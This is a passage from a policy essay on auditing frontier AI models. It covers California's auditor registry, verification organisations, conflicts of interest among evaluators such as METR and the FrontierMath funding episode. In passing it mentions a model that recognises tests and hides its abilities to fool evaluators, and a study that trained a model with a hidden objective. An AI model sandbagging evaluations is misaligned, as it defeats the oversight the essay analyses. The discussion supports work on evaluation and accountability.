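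The ban applies to a fairly small part of AI evaluation. A covered audit is one that assesses internal controls, processes or systems that are "necessary for compliance with state law". A test of whether a model could help someone make a pathogen would normally fall outside this definition. METR's October review probably would too, since METR was assessing whether the risk from Anthropic's models was low, not whether the company was obeying California law. But an outside check on whether a developer had published and followed a safety framework could well count as a covered audit, because another California law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, requires the largest developers to do both.

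The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) describes an even narrower earlier draft of the bill, which covered only audits required by state statute at a time when no statute required any. The enacted version also covers voluntary audits if they concern compliance with state law. There was still no statutory audit requirement in July 2026, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). Earlier versions of several bills, including the one that became the 2025 transparency act, required an independent audit, but lawmakers removed the requirement before passing them.

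Applicants for registration must give their business name and contact details, the California laws they audit under, any certifications or accreditations they hold, and a description of their services in up to 500 words. They must also submit a standard operating procedure that names the standards they apply and explains the basis for any claim that their methods are accurate, with redactions for trade secrets. The act requires no exam, degree or minimum experience, and gives no ground for refusing an applicant. Registered auditors must staff each audit with people who collectively have the necessary skills, but they judge this for themselves unless someone complains. The agency may adopt further standards, including on competence, so it could add an exam later.

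The registry may also be expensive. The agency estimated that an earlier draft of the bill would cost it $5–10 million a year, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025). The enacted text lets the agency charge annual fees up to the reasonable cost of running the scheme. If 50 auditors registered and their fees covered that estimate in full, each would pay $100,000–200,000 a year. A large accounting firm could afford that, but it might deter small research groups from registering.

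**Independence.** The main rules are these:

- An auditor may not audit a company if a financial, business, employment or other tie would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. Reasonable pay for the audit does not count as such a tie.
- An auditor may not evaluate its own work, such as a control that it designed for the company.
- A firm may not assign someone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the company in a role with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.
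- An individual may not seek, negotiate or accept a job with the company while taking part in the audit.

The last rule is much weaker than the original. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405* (2025) records that the bill, as introduced, barred an auditor from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after finishing the audit. Under the enacted text, an individual can start work for the company within days of finishing the audit, as long as the two sides did not discuss the job beforehand.

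The auditor must give its report to the audited company, but the act does not require anyone to publish it or send it to the state. The act sensibly requires the report to set out the audit's scope, its results and the evidence for them, suitable remedies for any deficiency, and whether the company followed its own safety standards within that scope. The report must also describe the audit's limitations, including material gaps in access. The auditor signs a statement that the audit met the act's requirements and keeps the evidence for at least 10 years. Regulators, insurers and citizens can read any of this only if the company chooses to share it or another law gives them access.

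Any person can report misconduct through the agency's website, and auditors may not silence or punish employees who do so. The agency may investigate. If it finds a violation, it can remove the auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general, after giving the auditor written notice and a chance to fix the problem or contest the decision. The act sets no fines of its own. Outsiders will struggle to make useful complaints because they may never see an audit report, and a company that got a lenient one has little reason to object. Most well-founded complaints will therefore have to come from the auditor's own staff. Removal applies to the registered auditor, which is often a firm, and the act does not stop the individuals responsible from joining another registered firm.

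Licensed accountants and accounting firms must register too, but the act treats them as meeting its rules on independence, competence and reports if they follow California's accountancy law, the AICPA's code and the AICPA's attestation standards. If the agency decides that an accountant in good standing has broken the act, it notifies the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates. Accountants therefore face a much stronger deterrent than other AI auditors, because an experienced disciplinary body has power over a licence they badly need. But the exemption appears to cover any extra competence standard that the agency adopts under the same provision, so an accounting firm might avoid an AI-specific test that a specialist evaluator had to pass, although the AICPA's duty of competence would still apply to the firm.

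AB 1405 has one drafting problem that the agency should settle early. The ban applies to any "person" who conducts a covered audit, and the definition of a covered audit does not say that the auditor must be an outsider. Read literally, the ban could stop a developer's internal audit team from checking the company's legal compliance, since employees could hardly meet the independence rules. Lawmakers probably did not intend this, because they define an AI auditor as someone who works "on behalf of a third party".

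### New York City's mandate without a register

California regulated auditors before requiring audits, while New York City required audits first. Its Local Law 144, passed in 2021 and enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tools. The law defines independence, but auditors need no registration, certificate or exam.

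The Assembly committee's analysis of AB 1405 attributes the existence of many AI auditing firms largely to the law, and names Holistic AI, Rocket-Hire and Babl. This is useful evidence against the fear that nobody will enter the field until a profession exists.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. They found 18 published audit reports, posted by fewer than 5% of the employers, and 13 notices to candidates. The law covers only tools that replace human judgement or substantially assist it, and employers decide for themselves whether their tools qualify. An employer with no posted audit may therefore have no such tool, may have read the definition narrowly, or may be ignoring the law, and outsiders cannot tell which.

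The city did little to check whether companies complied with the law. A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller found that the department that enforces it had received only two complaints in two years. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

A register of auditors would not have fixed most of this, because the main failures were a vague scope and weak enforcement against employers. California could repeat both mistakes. Companies and auditors will initially decide whether an audit is "covered", and the agency investigates when it receives a report. If few people can tell that an audit has happened, few will report an unregistered auditor.

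### Independent verification organisations

On the day he signed AB 1405, Newsom also signed SB 813, which creates an official status for auditors with greater expertise. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* records the signing, and the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) is dated 9 September. Some commentary mistakenly says that the bill failed, possibly because it changed so much. Lawmakers dropped a provision in a 2025 version that would have given developers a presumption against liability for harm if a private body had certified their model, and one in a June 2026 version that would have set up a state commission to write safety standards.

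The final version of SB 813 requires the Government Operations Agency to publish criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating independent verification organisations, or IVOs. The agency must consider whether applicants have enough technical expertise, manage conflicts of interest and are free from the assessed company's control. The company may pay an IVO at market rates, but the payment cannot depend on the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation, for instance over misleading audit reports or lapses in cybersecurity. This makes SB 813 a form of certification. It does not require developers to hire an IVO, and the main legal benefit of hiring one is slight. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the act is relevant evidence but does not decide the case.

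The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) creates a pilot programme with a somewhat stronger incentive. The state's consumer protection department will approve up to five IVOs from October 2027, and the pilot will end in March 2031. Applicants propose which harms they will cover, what level of risk is acceptable and how they will measure it. A developer whose model passes can use the verification as evidence in private lawsuits over injury or property damage, but not against the state. It loses that benefit if it behaved recklessly, misled the IVO or ignored a required correction. Fathom, a non-profit that promotes the IVO model and sponsored SB 813, has welcomed the pilot as a long-awaited proof of concept for the country.

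The pilot will probably show less than that. The department must evaluate it by the end of 2028, only 15 months after it starts. That is long enough to learn whether developers sign up and what verification costs, but far too short to learn whether verified models cause fewer rare disasters. The results may also make the scheme look more effective than it is, because careful developers are more likely to volunteer. Letting developers choose among competing verifiers also tempts them to pick a lenient one.

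Of these measures, only the federal *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would both license evaluators and require developers to use them. The requirement would apply to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development over three years. Each would have to retain an IVO licensed by a new under secretary in the Commerce Department, who could grant a licence only after finding that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and had an adequate plan for assessing developers. The IVO would get access to unredacted materials and report at least every six months, to the government and the developer at the same time.

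Under the bill, an IVO would also lose its licence if a model it had verified failed to keep catastrophic risk acceptable, unless the IVO had identified the failure, recommended an adequate fix and been ignored. This gives IVOs a strong reason to look hard for problems, but it also encourages them to protect themselves by listing every conceivable weakness, which could make the serious ones harder to notice. Because "acceptable" means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, the under secretary would often have to make a contestable judgement before revoking a licence.

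| | AB 1405 | SB 813 | Connecticut pilot | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of control | Registration, with a ban on unregistered covered audits | Voluntary designation | Approval of up to five IVOs | Licence |
| Must developers use it? | The act requires no audits | No | No | Yes, the largest ones |
| Check on competence at entry | None | Agency will set criteria | Department reviews methods and staff qualifications | Government must find the IVO's plan adequate |
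| Status | Law; ban starts January 2029 | Law; criteria due by January 2028 | Passed; takes effect October 2027 | Bill in House committee as of September 2026 |

The FRONTIER Act is unlikely to pass soon. It went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 23 July (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Unless both chambers pass the bill before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

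If it did pass, it could leave part of California's scheme with little to regulate. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that states could no longer impose new obligations on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing or incident reports, and names California's 2025 transparency act as a target. AB 1405 regulates auditors, so it might survive. But it covers only audits of compliance with state law, and much less state law would apply to frontier models.

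None of these schemes will be running when the developers that signed the White House accord hire their external auditors. For now, those developers must judge an auditor's competence themselves, and the public must trust their choice.

### Whether gatekeeping shrinks a scarce pool

Few organisations can evaluate frontier models, so any rule that turns some away could leave dangerous models untested. Kleiner and Soltas's finding that licensing reduces employment supports this objection. Several weak evaluators together can also be worth nearly as much as one good one. In the earlier example, one clean result from a weak test lowered the chance that a model was dangerous only from 20% to about 15%, but four such results would lower it to about 6% if the tests miss things independently of one another.

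In practice their misses will often overlap. A model that recognises tests and hides its abilities may fool all four evaluators in the same way. Still, the calculation is a good argument for letting anyone test models and publish the results. Entry rules can allow this by restricting only who may issue the formal opinion that a law, regulator or insurer relies on. AB 1405 roughly does this, since its ban applies only to covered audits. Research, criticism and policy advice should stay open to everyone, not least because licensing policy advice would restrict political speech.

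A shortage of evaluators is a weaker reason to drop standards for formal opinions, because a clean result from a weak evaluator can do harm if people treat it as equal to one from a strong evaluator and release a model they would otherwise have held back. The sensible response to scarcity is to make it easier for competent people to enter the field. The FRONTIER Act has two provisions that help. Licensed IVOs may subcontract parts of an assessment to specialists, who must meet the same rules on qualifications and conflicts of interest for that work, while the IVO stays responsible for the whole. A small group that tests only for biological risks could then contribute without building a full auditing firm. The duty to hire an IVO also begins no earlier than a year after the government licenses the first one with room for clients, so audits would not be required before anyone could supply them.

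What an entry test measures matters more than whether there is one. Requiring degrees and years of experience would exclude many capable people in a field this young, so a practical test would be fairer. American clinical laboratories must regularly analyse samples whose contents they do not know, and an accreditor could similarly have candidates examine AI models with undisclosed properties. Anthropic researchers tried a version of this in 2025, when they trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded, and the one that failed had no access to the model's internal parameters or training data. A test of this kind therefore has to give all candidates the same access if it is to measure skill.

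Suppose the accreditor plants a dangerous capability in each of 20 models and requires evaluators to find at least 14. An evaluator who catches 90% of such capabilities would pass more than 99% of the time, and one who catches 30% would almost never pass. Real dangers may be harder to find than planted ones, and the test models would cost money to make and keep secret. But the results would give people who rely on evaluations some evidence of how often an evaluator's tests catch dangerous capabilities, which they now almost entirely lack.

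In a letter opposing AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and other industry groups called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent" and complained that it had no robust framework for auditors' professional conduct. The Assembly committee that quoted the letter inferred that the missing framework was the main obstacle to mandatory audits. The complaint was largely accurate, but it was an odd reason to oppose a bill that would supply part of the framework. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that the two California laws were a first step towards a system with "more required or expected audits".

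California has about two years before its ban takes effect. If the agency uses that time to develop a practical test and keeps fees low for small groups, the registry could increase the number of competent evaluators by showing newcomers what to learn and helping clients find them. If the agency only collects 500-word descriptions, buyers will learn only that a registered auditor has paid a fee. The act requires the agency to state that registration is not an endorsement. But it also requires auditors to display their registration number on every advertisement for covered audits, and many buyers will mistake the number for an endorsement.

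## Conflicts of interest: disclosure, recusal and job changes

AB 1405 bars auditors from negotiating a job with a company they are auditing, but it won't cover most frontier evaluations, so evaluators largely write their own rules on such conflicts. During METR's November study of Anthropic, one of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job, which METR disclosed. The checklist for AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard, includes a question about whether staff on the evaluation were working for the developer at the same time, and METR answered "No".

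Both statements were accurate. A conflict of interest does not always bias a judgement, and nothing suggests that this evaluator was lenient towards Anthropic. But readers cannot check this, because Anthropic redacted most of METR's best evidence.

### Ties and remedies

Professions use four main remedies for conflicts of interest. Disclosure means telling readers about the tie and leaving them to judge. Recusal takes the person off the evaluation. Divestment ends the tie, usually by selling shares. A waiting period requires time to pass before an evaluator may judge a former employer or join a company they have judged.

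| Tie | Remedy that fits | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Shares in the developer or a competitor | Divestment, or recusal until the shares are sold | Shares in private companies can be hard to sell |
| Recent job at the developer | Disclosure for several years; recusal from judging one's own past work | Former staff are among the few people who know the systems |
| Job talks with the developer | Recusal until the talks end | Early, informal talks are easy to hide |
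| Hope of a job, without talks | Waiting period after the evaluation | Makes evaluation a less attractive career |
| Past consulting for the developer | Disclosure; recusal from anything the consultant worked on | Consulting contracts are often confidential |
| Donors with stakes in developers | Disclosure of the stakes; a limit on reliance on any one donor | Evaluators may not know what their donors own |
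| Family and friends at the developer | Recusal for partners and close relatives; disclosure for friends | Privacy |
| Shared beliefs | A mix of evaluators with different outlooks | Nobody can sell or suspend a belief |
| Wish to be given access again | Access guaranteed in advance | Developers control access |

Rules tend to be strictest about shares, which are easy to define and count, but the prospect of a job can be worth far more. An evaluator who owns $100,000 of a developer's shares would lose $5,000 if a harsh report cut the share price by 5%. Suppose a second evaluator owns no shares, earns $200,000 a year and hopes for a job at the developer that pays $800,000. Four years in that job would be worth an extra $2.4 million. If a harsh report lowered the chance of an offer by only five percentage points, the expected loss would be $120,000.

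### What AEF-1 requires

The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of 12 research organisations, published AEF-1 on 4 December 2025. Transluce, a non-profit that tests AI models, founded the Forum and chairs it, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. The standard is about 19 pages long, and these are its main provisions on conflicts:

- **Control (section 2.2).** The developer "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator".
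- **Policy (section 2.3).** The evaluator must publish a conflict-of-interest policy for its independent evaluations and put it into practice.
- **Disclosure (section 2.4).** The evaluator must clearly disclose potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation. More specific questions follow, including one on equity stakes and one on whether any staff on the evaluation "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors".

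Evaluators fill in the checklist themselves. Section 2.4 requires them to disclose ties, so a "yes" alerts readers to a tie but does not seem to remove anyone from the work. AEF-1 leaves recusal largely to the policy that each evaluator writes under section 2.3, and those policies differ.

Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, last updated on 3 November 2026, bars people from evaluating a developer's systems if they work for that developer or have a significant financial interest in it, including one held through a spouse, partner or dependant. Transluce accepts donations from developers' employees and reports how much they give. In 2025, 32% of its revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted gifts.

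METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, but it uses large amounts of free access to the companies' models. It promises to reduce conflicts where it can and to disclose the rest. Under its policy, staff must imagine publishing every detail of a conflict and of the conflicted person's part in the work, then ask whether a reasonable outsider would trust the assessment materially less.

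METR's test is good because it does not depend on whether the evaluator feels biased. Transluce's figures are exact, but its policy counts only donors who worked for a developer when they gave. Someone who left Anthropic last year with valuable shares in the company and then donated would not be counted in the 32%.

### The missing look-back period

The most detailed criticism of these arrangements comes from Joe Bak-Coleman, a computational social scientist. His *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), published on 28 November, argued that money and job moves tie the Forum's members closely to the companies they judge. People involved in the Forum's work responded by pointing him to the AEF-1 standard. On 3 December, he published *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), which describes the standard as full of loopholes.

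His best point is about time. The employment question covers only people who work for the developer during the evaluation, so it misses someone who left last month, finished a consulting job last week or has an offer in hand. METR's "No" is one of his examples. He gives two others:

- Luke Hewitt advised OpenAI on the risk that AI could manipulate people's opinions, and OpenAI lists him as a contributor to its safety document for the model GPT-4o. He later co-wrote a Transluce report on mental health that evaluated GPT-4o.
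- Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR in 2025. He then worked on METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed misalignment risks at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The report's AEF-1 checklist does not mention his recent job.

Neither example is evidence of a biased finding. Hewitt consulted on a different risk from the one he later evaluated, and a former employee may be biased against a company as easily as in favour of it. *Wired* reported in December 2025 that Cunningham had left OpenAI after warning colleagues that its economic research was turning into advocacy. Readers would still want to know about his old job, whether they suspected bias for or against the company.

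Other fields do set time limits, some for disclosure and some for recusal. The journal *PNAS* treats competing interests as relevant if they arose in the 48 months before an author submitted a paper, and the disclosure form that many medical journals share covers the previous 36 months. In both cases, authors only have to disclose the interests. American cardiology guideline panels have traditionally looked back only 12 months, but members with a relevant tie may not vote on a recommendation, though they may discuss it.

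Audit law also imposes outright bans for short periods. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, an American accounting firm may not audit a listed company if the company's chief executive or a top finance officer worked on the company's audit for that firm within the previous year. European Union law instead restricts the individual, requiring the lead auditor of a listed company to wait two years before taking a senior management job there.

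The European approach would suit AI evaluators better. A listed company must have an auditor, so it has a reason not to hire someone whose move would disqualify its accounting firm. AI developers mostly choose whether to be evaluated at all, so under a rule like the American one, a developer could get rid of a strict evaluator by hiring a member of the evaluator's staff.

A waiting period would probably need a statute. METR is based in California, where the law voids most contracts that stop people from taking a job, so METR could not simply write a one-year ban into its employment contracts. California lawmakers removed a 12-month ban from AB 1405.

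Under the AICPA's code, a member of an audit team who discusses a job with the client must tell the accounting firm and leave the audit until the talks end. A similar rule would have required METR's evaluator to do the same. Recusal is more disruptive in a group of about 35 people than in a firm of thousands, especially if the person has rare skills, but an evaluator who cannot step aside from a project can usually postpone the job talks.

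In AEF-1's defence, its general duty to disclose relevant conflicts is broader than its checklist, and METR presumably disclosed the job talks because it looked beyond the literal question. Bak-Coleman claims only that no specific prompt in the checklist would catch his examples. But people under pressure answer only the question asked. An easy fix is possible, since the checklist could ask whether anyone on the team has worked or consulted for the developer or a direct competitor in the past four years, or has discussed a job with either in the past year.

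### Competitors, relatives and donors

Section 2.2 forbids the developer under evaluation from controlling the evaluator but does not mention control by the developer's rivals. Taken alone, it would let OpenAI control an evaluator that judges Anthropic, even though a rival gains from a harsh report. The cardiology guidelines close this gap by counting ties to any company whose product competes with one under discussion.

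Bak-Coleman's example is Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. OpenAI named it as an embedded assessor in November 2026, and Anthropic had invested in it in April 2025. If Anthropic still owns the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it. As Bak-Coleman acknowledges, the public announcements do not indicate whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, and a minority investment often brings none. AEF-1's disclosure rule partly covers the gap in section 2.2. Under its own policy, Transluce also discloses funding from a developer's immediate competitors and their employees.

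Ordinary business ties may be more common than investments. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it. It also names the consulting firm Accenture as one of Anthropic's evaluators. In December 2025 the two companies announced a partnership to bring Claude to businesses, with training for about 30,000 Accenture staff. Accenture's revenue is about $70 billion a year, so it hardly depends on Anthropic and could pass Anthropic's test. It would probably fail the stricter test in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which rules out other significant commercial business between an evaluator and the company it evaluates.

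AEF-1 covers shares that belong to a spouse, partner or dependant. Bak-Coleman describes a hypothetical evaluator who has given his shares in a developer to his sister, who co-founded the company and still works there. His father has invested in the developer and funds him through a charity. The checklist has no question that would reveal the sister's or the father's involvement.

Bak-Coleman also complains that AEF-1 ignores existing practice on conflicts, but this is less fair here because AEF-1 defines "immediate family" in almost the same words as the SEC's rules for auditors. The SEC also defines a wider group that adds parents, siblings and adult children. If anyone in that group has an accounting role at the audited company, for instance, the auditor is not independent. AEF-1 could adopt this wider group too, replacing accounting roles with safety research roles.

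No list of forbidden ties will cover every friendship. In 2016 EY paid $9.3 million to settle SEC charges over two audit partners who had grown too close to their clients. One was in a romantic relationship with a client's chief accounting officer, and the other had spent heavily on travel and entertainment with a client's finance chief. The SEC could act because its rules contain a general standard of independence as well as such a list. AEF-1 also has a general duty, but no regulator enforces it.

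Donors are the hardest of these ties to trace. Bak-Coleman faults AEF-1 for letting an evaluator's donors have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. METR's list of supporters includes two funding sources linked to early Anthropic investors. One is Schmidt Sciences, which the former Google chief Eric Schmidt co-founded. The other is grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Tallinn led Anthropic's first big funding round in 2021, and Schmidt took part.

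METR bars gifts from developers' employees but not from developers' investors, and its list does not mention Tallinn's or Schmidt's investment. A donor's stake in a developer is a weaker tie than a payment from the developer, since Tallinn and Schmidt do not commission METR's evaluations. But an early investor in Anthropic may have far more at stake than most of its employees, so it is odd to refuse the employees' money and accept the investor's without comment. METR could ask large donors whether they own shares in developers and publish the answers.

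### The wish to be invited back

An evaluator with no shares, no job negotiations and no conflicted donors still needs the developer's permission to do the next evaluation. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 cannot address this dependence, and he is right, because a checklist about one evaluation does not control who gets access for the next.

METR has long depended on this kind of goodwill. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* described its early work with Anthropic, OpenAI and others as informal pilots. The companies had given METR some non-public access and free computing, but it did not yet have formal arrangements or commitments on access. Its position at Anthropic is now much stronger, though Anthropic can still end the arrangement. The blogger SE Gyges raised this as one of several objections in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), which concluded that it is not.

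METR's published findings are evidence against the worst version of this fear. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk from AI that speeds up AI research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR criticised the sample size, question framing and other aspects of a staff survey that Anthropic relied on. Anthropic then gave METR more access. In November, METR disagreed with the company again, about whether Anthropic's models had crossed a warning threshold.

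This record makes crude pressure unlikely, but it is weaker evidence about small concessions. An evaluator who wanted to keep working with a developer could criticise its arguments freely and still avoid saying that its models were too dangerous to use. In each review of the August report so far, METR has agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk was low, and that may be correct. METR has not yet made a truly unwelcome finding, so it is unknown how the arrangement would handle one.

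Publicity gives METR some protection, because outsiders would notice if Anthropic expelled it after a harsh report. They would be less likely to notice slower replies or less detailed data. A contract could reduce this risk by guaranteeing access for a fixed period, whatever the evaluator found, and by requiring the developer to explain publicly if it ended the arrangement early.

### Whether disclosure works

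AEF-1 relies mainly on disclosure, which is cheap and keeps scarce experts at work. Experiments suggest that it can also make things worse.

In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had students guess the value of coins in several jars. The guessers saw each jar briefly and from a distance, while advisers could examine it up close before suggesting a value. The researchers paid the guessers for accuracy. They paid some advisers for the guesser's accuracy too, but gave others a conflict of interest by paying them more when the guess was high. Only some guessers knew about the conflict.

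| | Average advice | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| No conflict | $16.48 | $14.21 |
| Conflict, not disclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 |
| Conflict, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 |

Disclosure made the advice $4.00 higher. Guessers who knew about the conflict trusted the advice less and took off an extra $2.67, but their guesses still rose by $1.33, and they earned less than guessers who did not know about it. The researchers thought that disclosure gave advisers a kind of moral permission to exaggerate, since the guessers had been warned. They thought it also gave advisers a reason to exaggerate, since advisers expected the guessers to discount the advice.

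The same three researchers found similar effects in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011). In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people who heard an adviser admit a conflict trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to follow it, because refusing would imply that the adviser was dishonest. The pressure fell when the disclosure came from someone other than the adviser, or when people could decide in private.

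These results may not fully apply to evaluators. The students advised a stranger once about a jar of coins and had no reputation to protect and no professional duties, whereas METR's name stays on its reports for years. Disclosing a conflict is therefore less likely to make an evaluator exaggerate. Regulators and insurers who read a published report also feel little of the social pressure that Sah and colleagues found.

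The guessers' failure to discount enough is more worrying, because experts seem to share it. Leslie John and colleagues' *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* (2019) describes a trial at a medical journal in which 838 reviewers assessed 1,480 papers. Reviewers who saw the authors' full disclosures before reading a paper gave almost the same quality scores as reviewers who did not. Some of the disclosed ties were probably harmless, so ignoring them was not always a mistake. Still, if trained reviewers make so little use of disclosures, a busy official reading a safety report is unlikely to do better.

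Disclosure rules may do more good by discouraging conflicts of interest than by revealing them. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to accept an incentive that would create a conflict. Advisers who would have to disclose the conflict were more likely to turn the incentive down. A rule that made evaluators publish every job discussion with a developer might similarly lead some of them to delay those discussions until the evaluation was over.

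Recusal has a different justification, which is that people cannot correct a bias they do not notice. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (2006), Moore, Philip Tetlock, Lloyd Tanlu and Max Bazerman argued that corruption explains few bad audits. They described "moral seduction", a gradual process in which auditors come to see ambiguous evidence as their clients do, without deciding to mislead anyone. The paper is mainly theoretical, but some of the four had helped run an experiment on 139 professional auditors. All the auditors judged the same accounts, and no money or career depended on their answers. Those who imagined that the company had hired them were, on average, 30% more likely to approve the accounts than those who imagined working for an outside investor.

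If this is right, an evaluator's sincerity does little to prevent bias, and the risk is greatest where the evidence is most ambiguous. Much of the redacted evidence in METR's November study was ambiguous, so the evaluator who was in talks about a job was working under the conditions in which Moore and colleagues would most expect an honest person's judgment to become biased.

An evaluator's ties would matter less if readers could see the evidence. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that the science of losing control of AI is too young for people to rely on opaque judgements. Developers will still keep some evidence secret, so a sensible rule would be stricter about conflicts when readers can see less. An evaluator who is discussing a job with the developer might reasonably contribute to a report that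 publishes all its data, but not to one whose data the developer has mostly redacted.

### OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath

In November 2024 the research group Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems for testing AI models. Existing models solved fewer than 2% of them. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25%. The same day, Epoch added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for supporting the benchmark.

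Few people noticed until January 2025, when a post on the online forum LessWrong reported that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's role. OpenAI had paid for the work and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, admitted that Epoch had made a mistake. Its contract had barred it from disclosing the partnership until around the time of o3's launch, and he wrote that Epoch should have negotiated harder. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems, and Epoch was preparing a separate set that OpenAI could not see.

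No evidence has emerged that OpenAI broke the agreement. In April 2025 Epoch tested the public release of o3, which solved about 10% of the problems. Epoch pointed out that OpenAI might have used more computing power or a different selection of problems, so the gap does not prove cheating. It also counts in Epoch's favour that it published a result so much lower than its funder's.

The mathematicians had the strongest complaint, because some might have refused to help OpenAI and the disclosure came after they had finished. The secrecy also damaged Epoch's and OpenAI's credibility, since it gave outsiders good reason to doubt a score that might have been honest. AEF-1, which did not exist at the time, has a duty to disclose relevant conflicts that would now cover this sort of funding, but a duty that applies when a report comes out would not have helped the contributors. Evaluators should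 refuse any contract that stops them from naming a funder to the people they recruit.

### The dispute over effective altruism

Many AI safety evaluators have links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put a lot of money into reducing the risk that AI destroys humanity. Its largest funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Bak-Coleman describes a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities set up evaluators, and staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. One of his examples is Page Hedley, who advised OpenAI on policy and ethics, worked for a philanthropy linked to effective altruism and now runs Guidelight, a member of the Forum. METR has similar links. Its co-founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI and DeepMind, according to the AXRP podcast episode *AI Evaluations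 with Beth Barnes* (2024).

Gyges makes the case against METR in more detail. Coefficient's main funders have invested in Anthropic, and its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works there and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. Open Philanthropy funded the organisation from which METR split off, and METR later received $10 million from a RAND programme that Coefficient had funded. Gyges suspects that Coefficient intended the money for METR all along but concedes this is impossible to prove. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees.

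Bak-Coleman likens the AI companies to BP and Shell, and asks how people would react if a charity funded by the oil companies' investors paid for their inspectors. He also cites a Cochrane review that found industry-sponsored drug and device studies were about a third more likely to reach favourable conclusions. The comparison with these studies is imperfect because manufacturers usually paid for them directly, while METR refuses developers' money.

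Bak-Coleman expects critics to reply that some of the billionaires have moved their shares into charitable vehicles and that former employees have sold theirs. These replies have some merit, since a person who has given up shares no longer gets richer when the price rises. But a charity that owns Anthropic shares has more to give away when Anthropic does well, so the groups it funds still have an indirect interest in the company's success.

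A better reply is that effective altruists fund evaluators mostly because they fear AI. An oil company's charity would want inspectors to find nothing, but many of METR's donors would see a missed danger as a disaster. People with these worries also started much of the field, and a rule against hiring them would exclude many of the people who know how to do the work. The adverse findings METR has published fit this account better than they fit the idea that Anthropic has captured it.

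Shared beliefs can still bias evaluators' judgement. They affect which dangers evaluators look for, so a group that worries about extinction may neglect fraud or discrimination. They also affect whom evaluators trust. Anthropic's founders came from the same circles as many evaluators and talk about risk in the same terms, which may make the company's explanations sound more reasonable than the same explanations would from Meta. Critics within the safety movement worry instead about why people go into evaluation. One response to *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, a LessWrong post, suggests that evaluation attracts people because it seems cooperative, while campaigning for regulation could cause conflict.

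Disclosure does little about any of this, and recusal would leave almost no evaluators. The second kind of bias can at least be tested. Someone could remove the developers' names from several safety reports, give them to evaluators with and without ties to effective altruism, and see whether those with ties judge Anthropic more harshly when they don't know whose report they are reading. To address bias in the choice of dangers, developers could add evaluators from fields such as aviation safety or consumer protection and publish where these evaluators disagree with METR.

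## Who chooses and pays the evaluator

Under the White House accord, each developer hires the external auditor who will judge it, and the accord does not bar it from hiring a different one the following year. Recusal cannot solve this conflict of interest. It works when one person has a tie to the developer and a colleague can take over, but everyone at the audit firm needs the fees, and so does everyone at the other firms the developer might hire.

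ForHumanity's code and California's SB 813, on independent verification organisations (IVOs), forbid fees that depend on the result. But an evaluator on a flat fee can still lose next year's contract, and the developer can immediately recognise a lenient report and reward it. A disciplinary committee would struggle to show that an evaluator had softened a report to keep the work, because a developer does not have to explain why it changed evaluators.

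### How competition can lower standards

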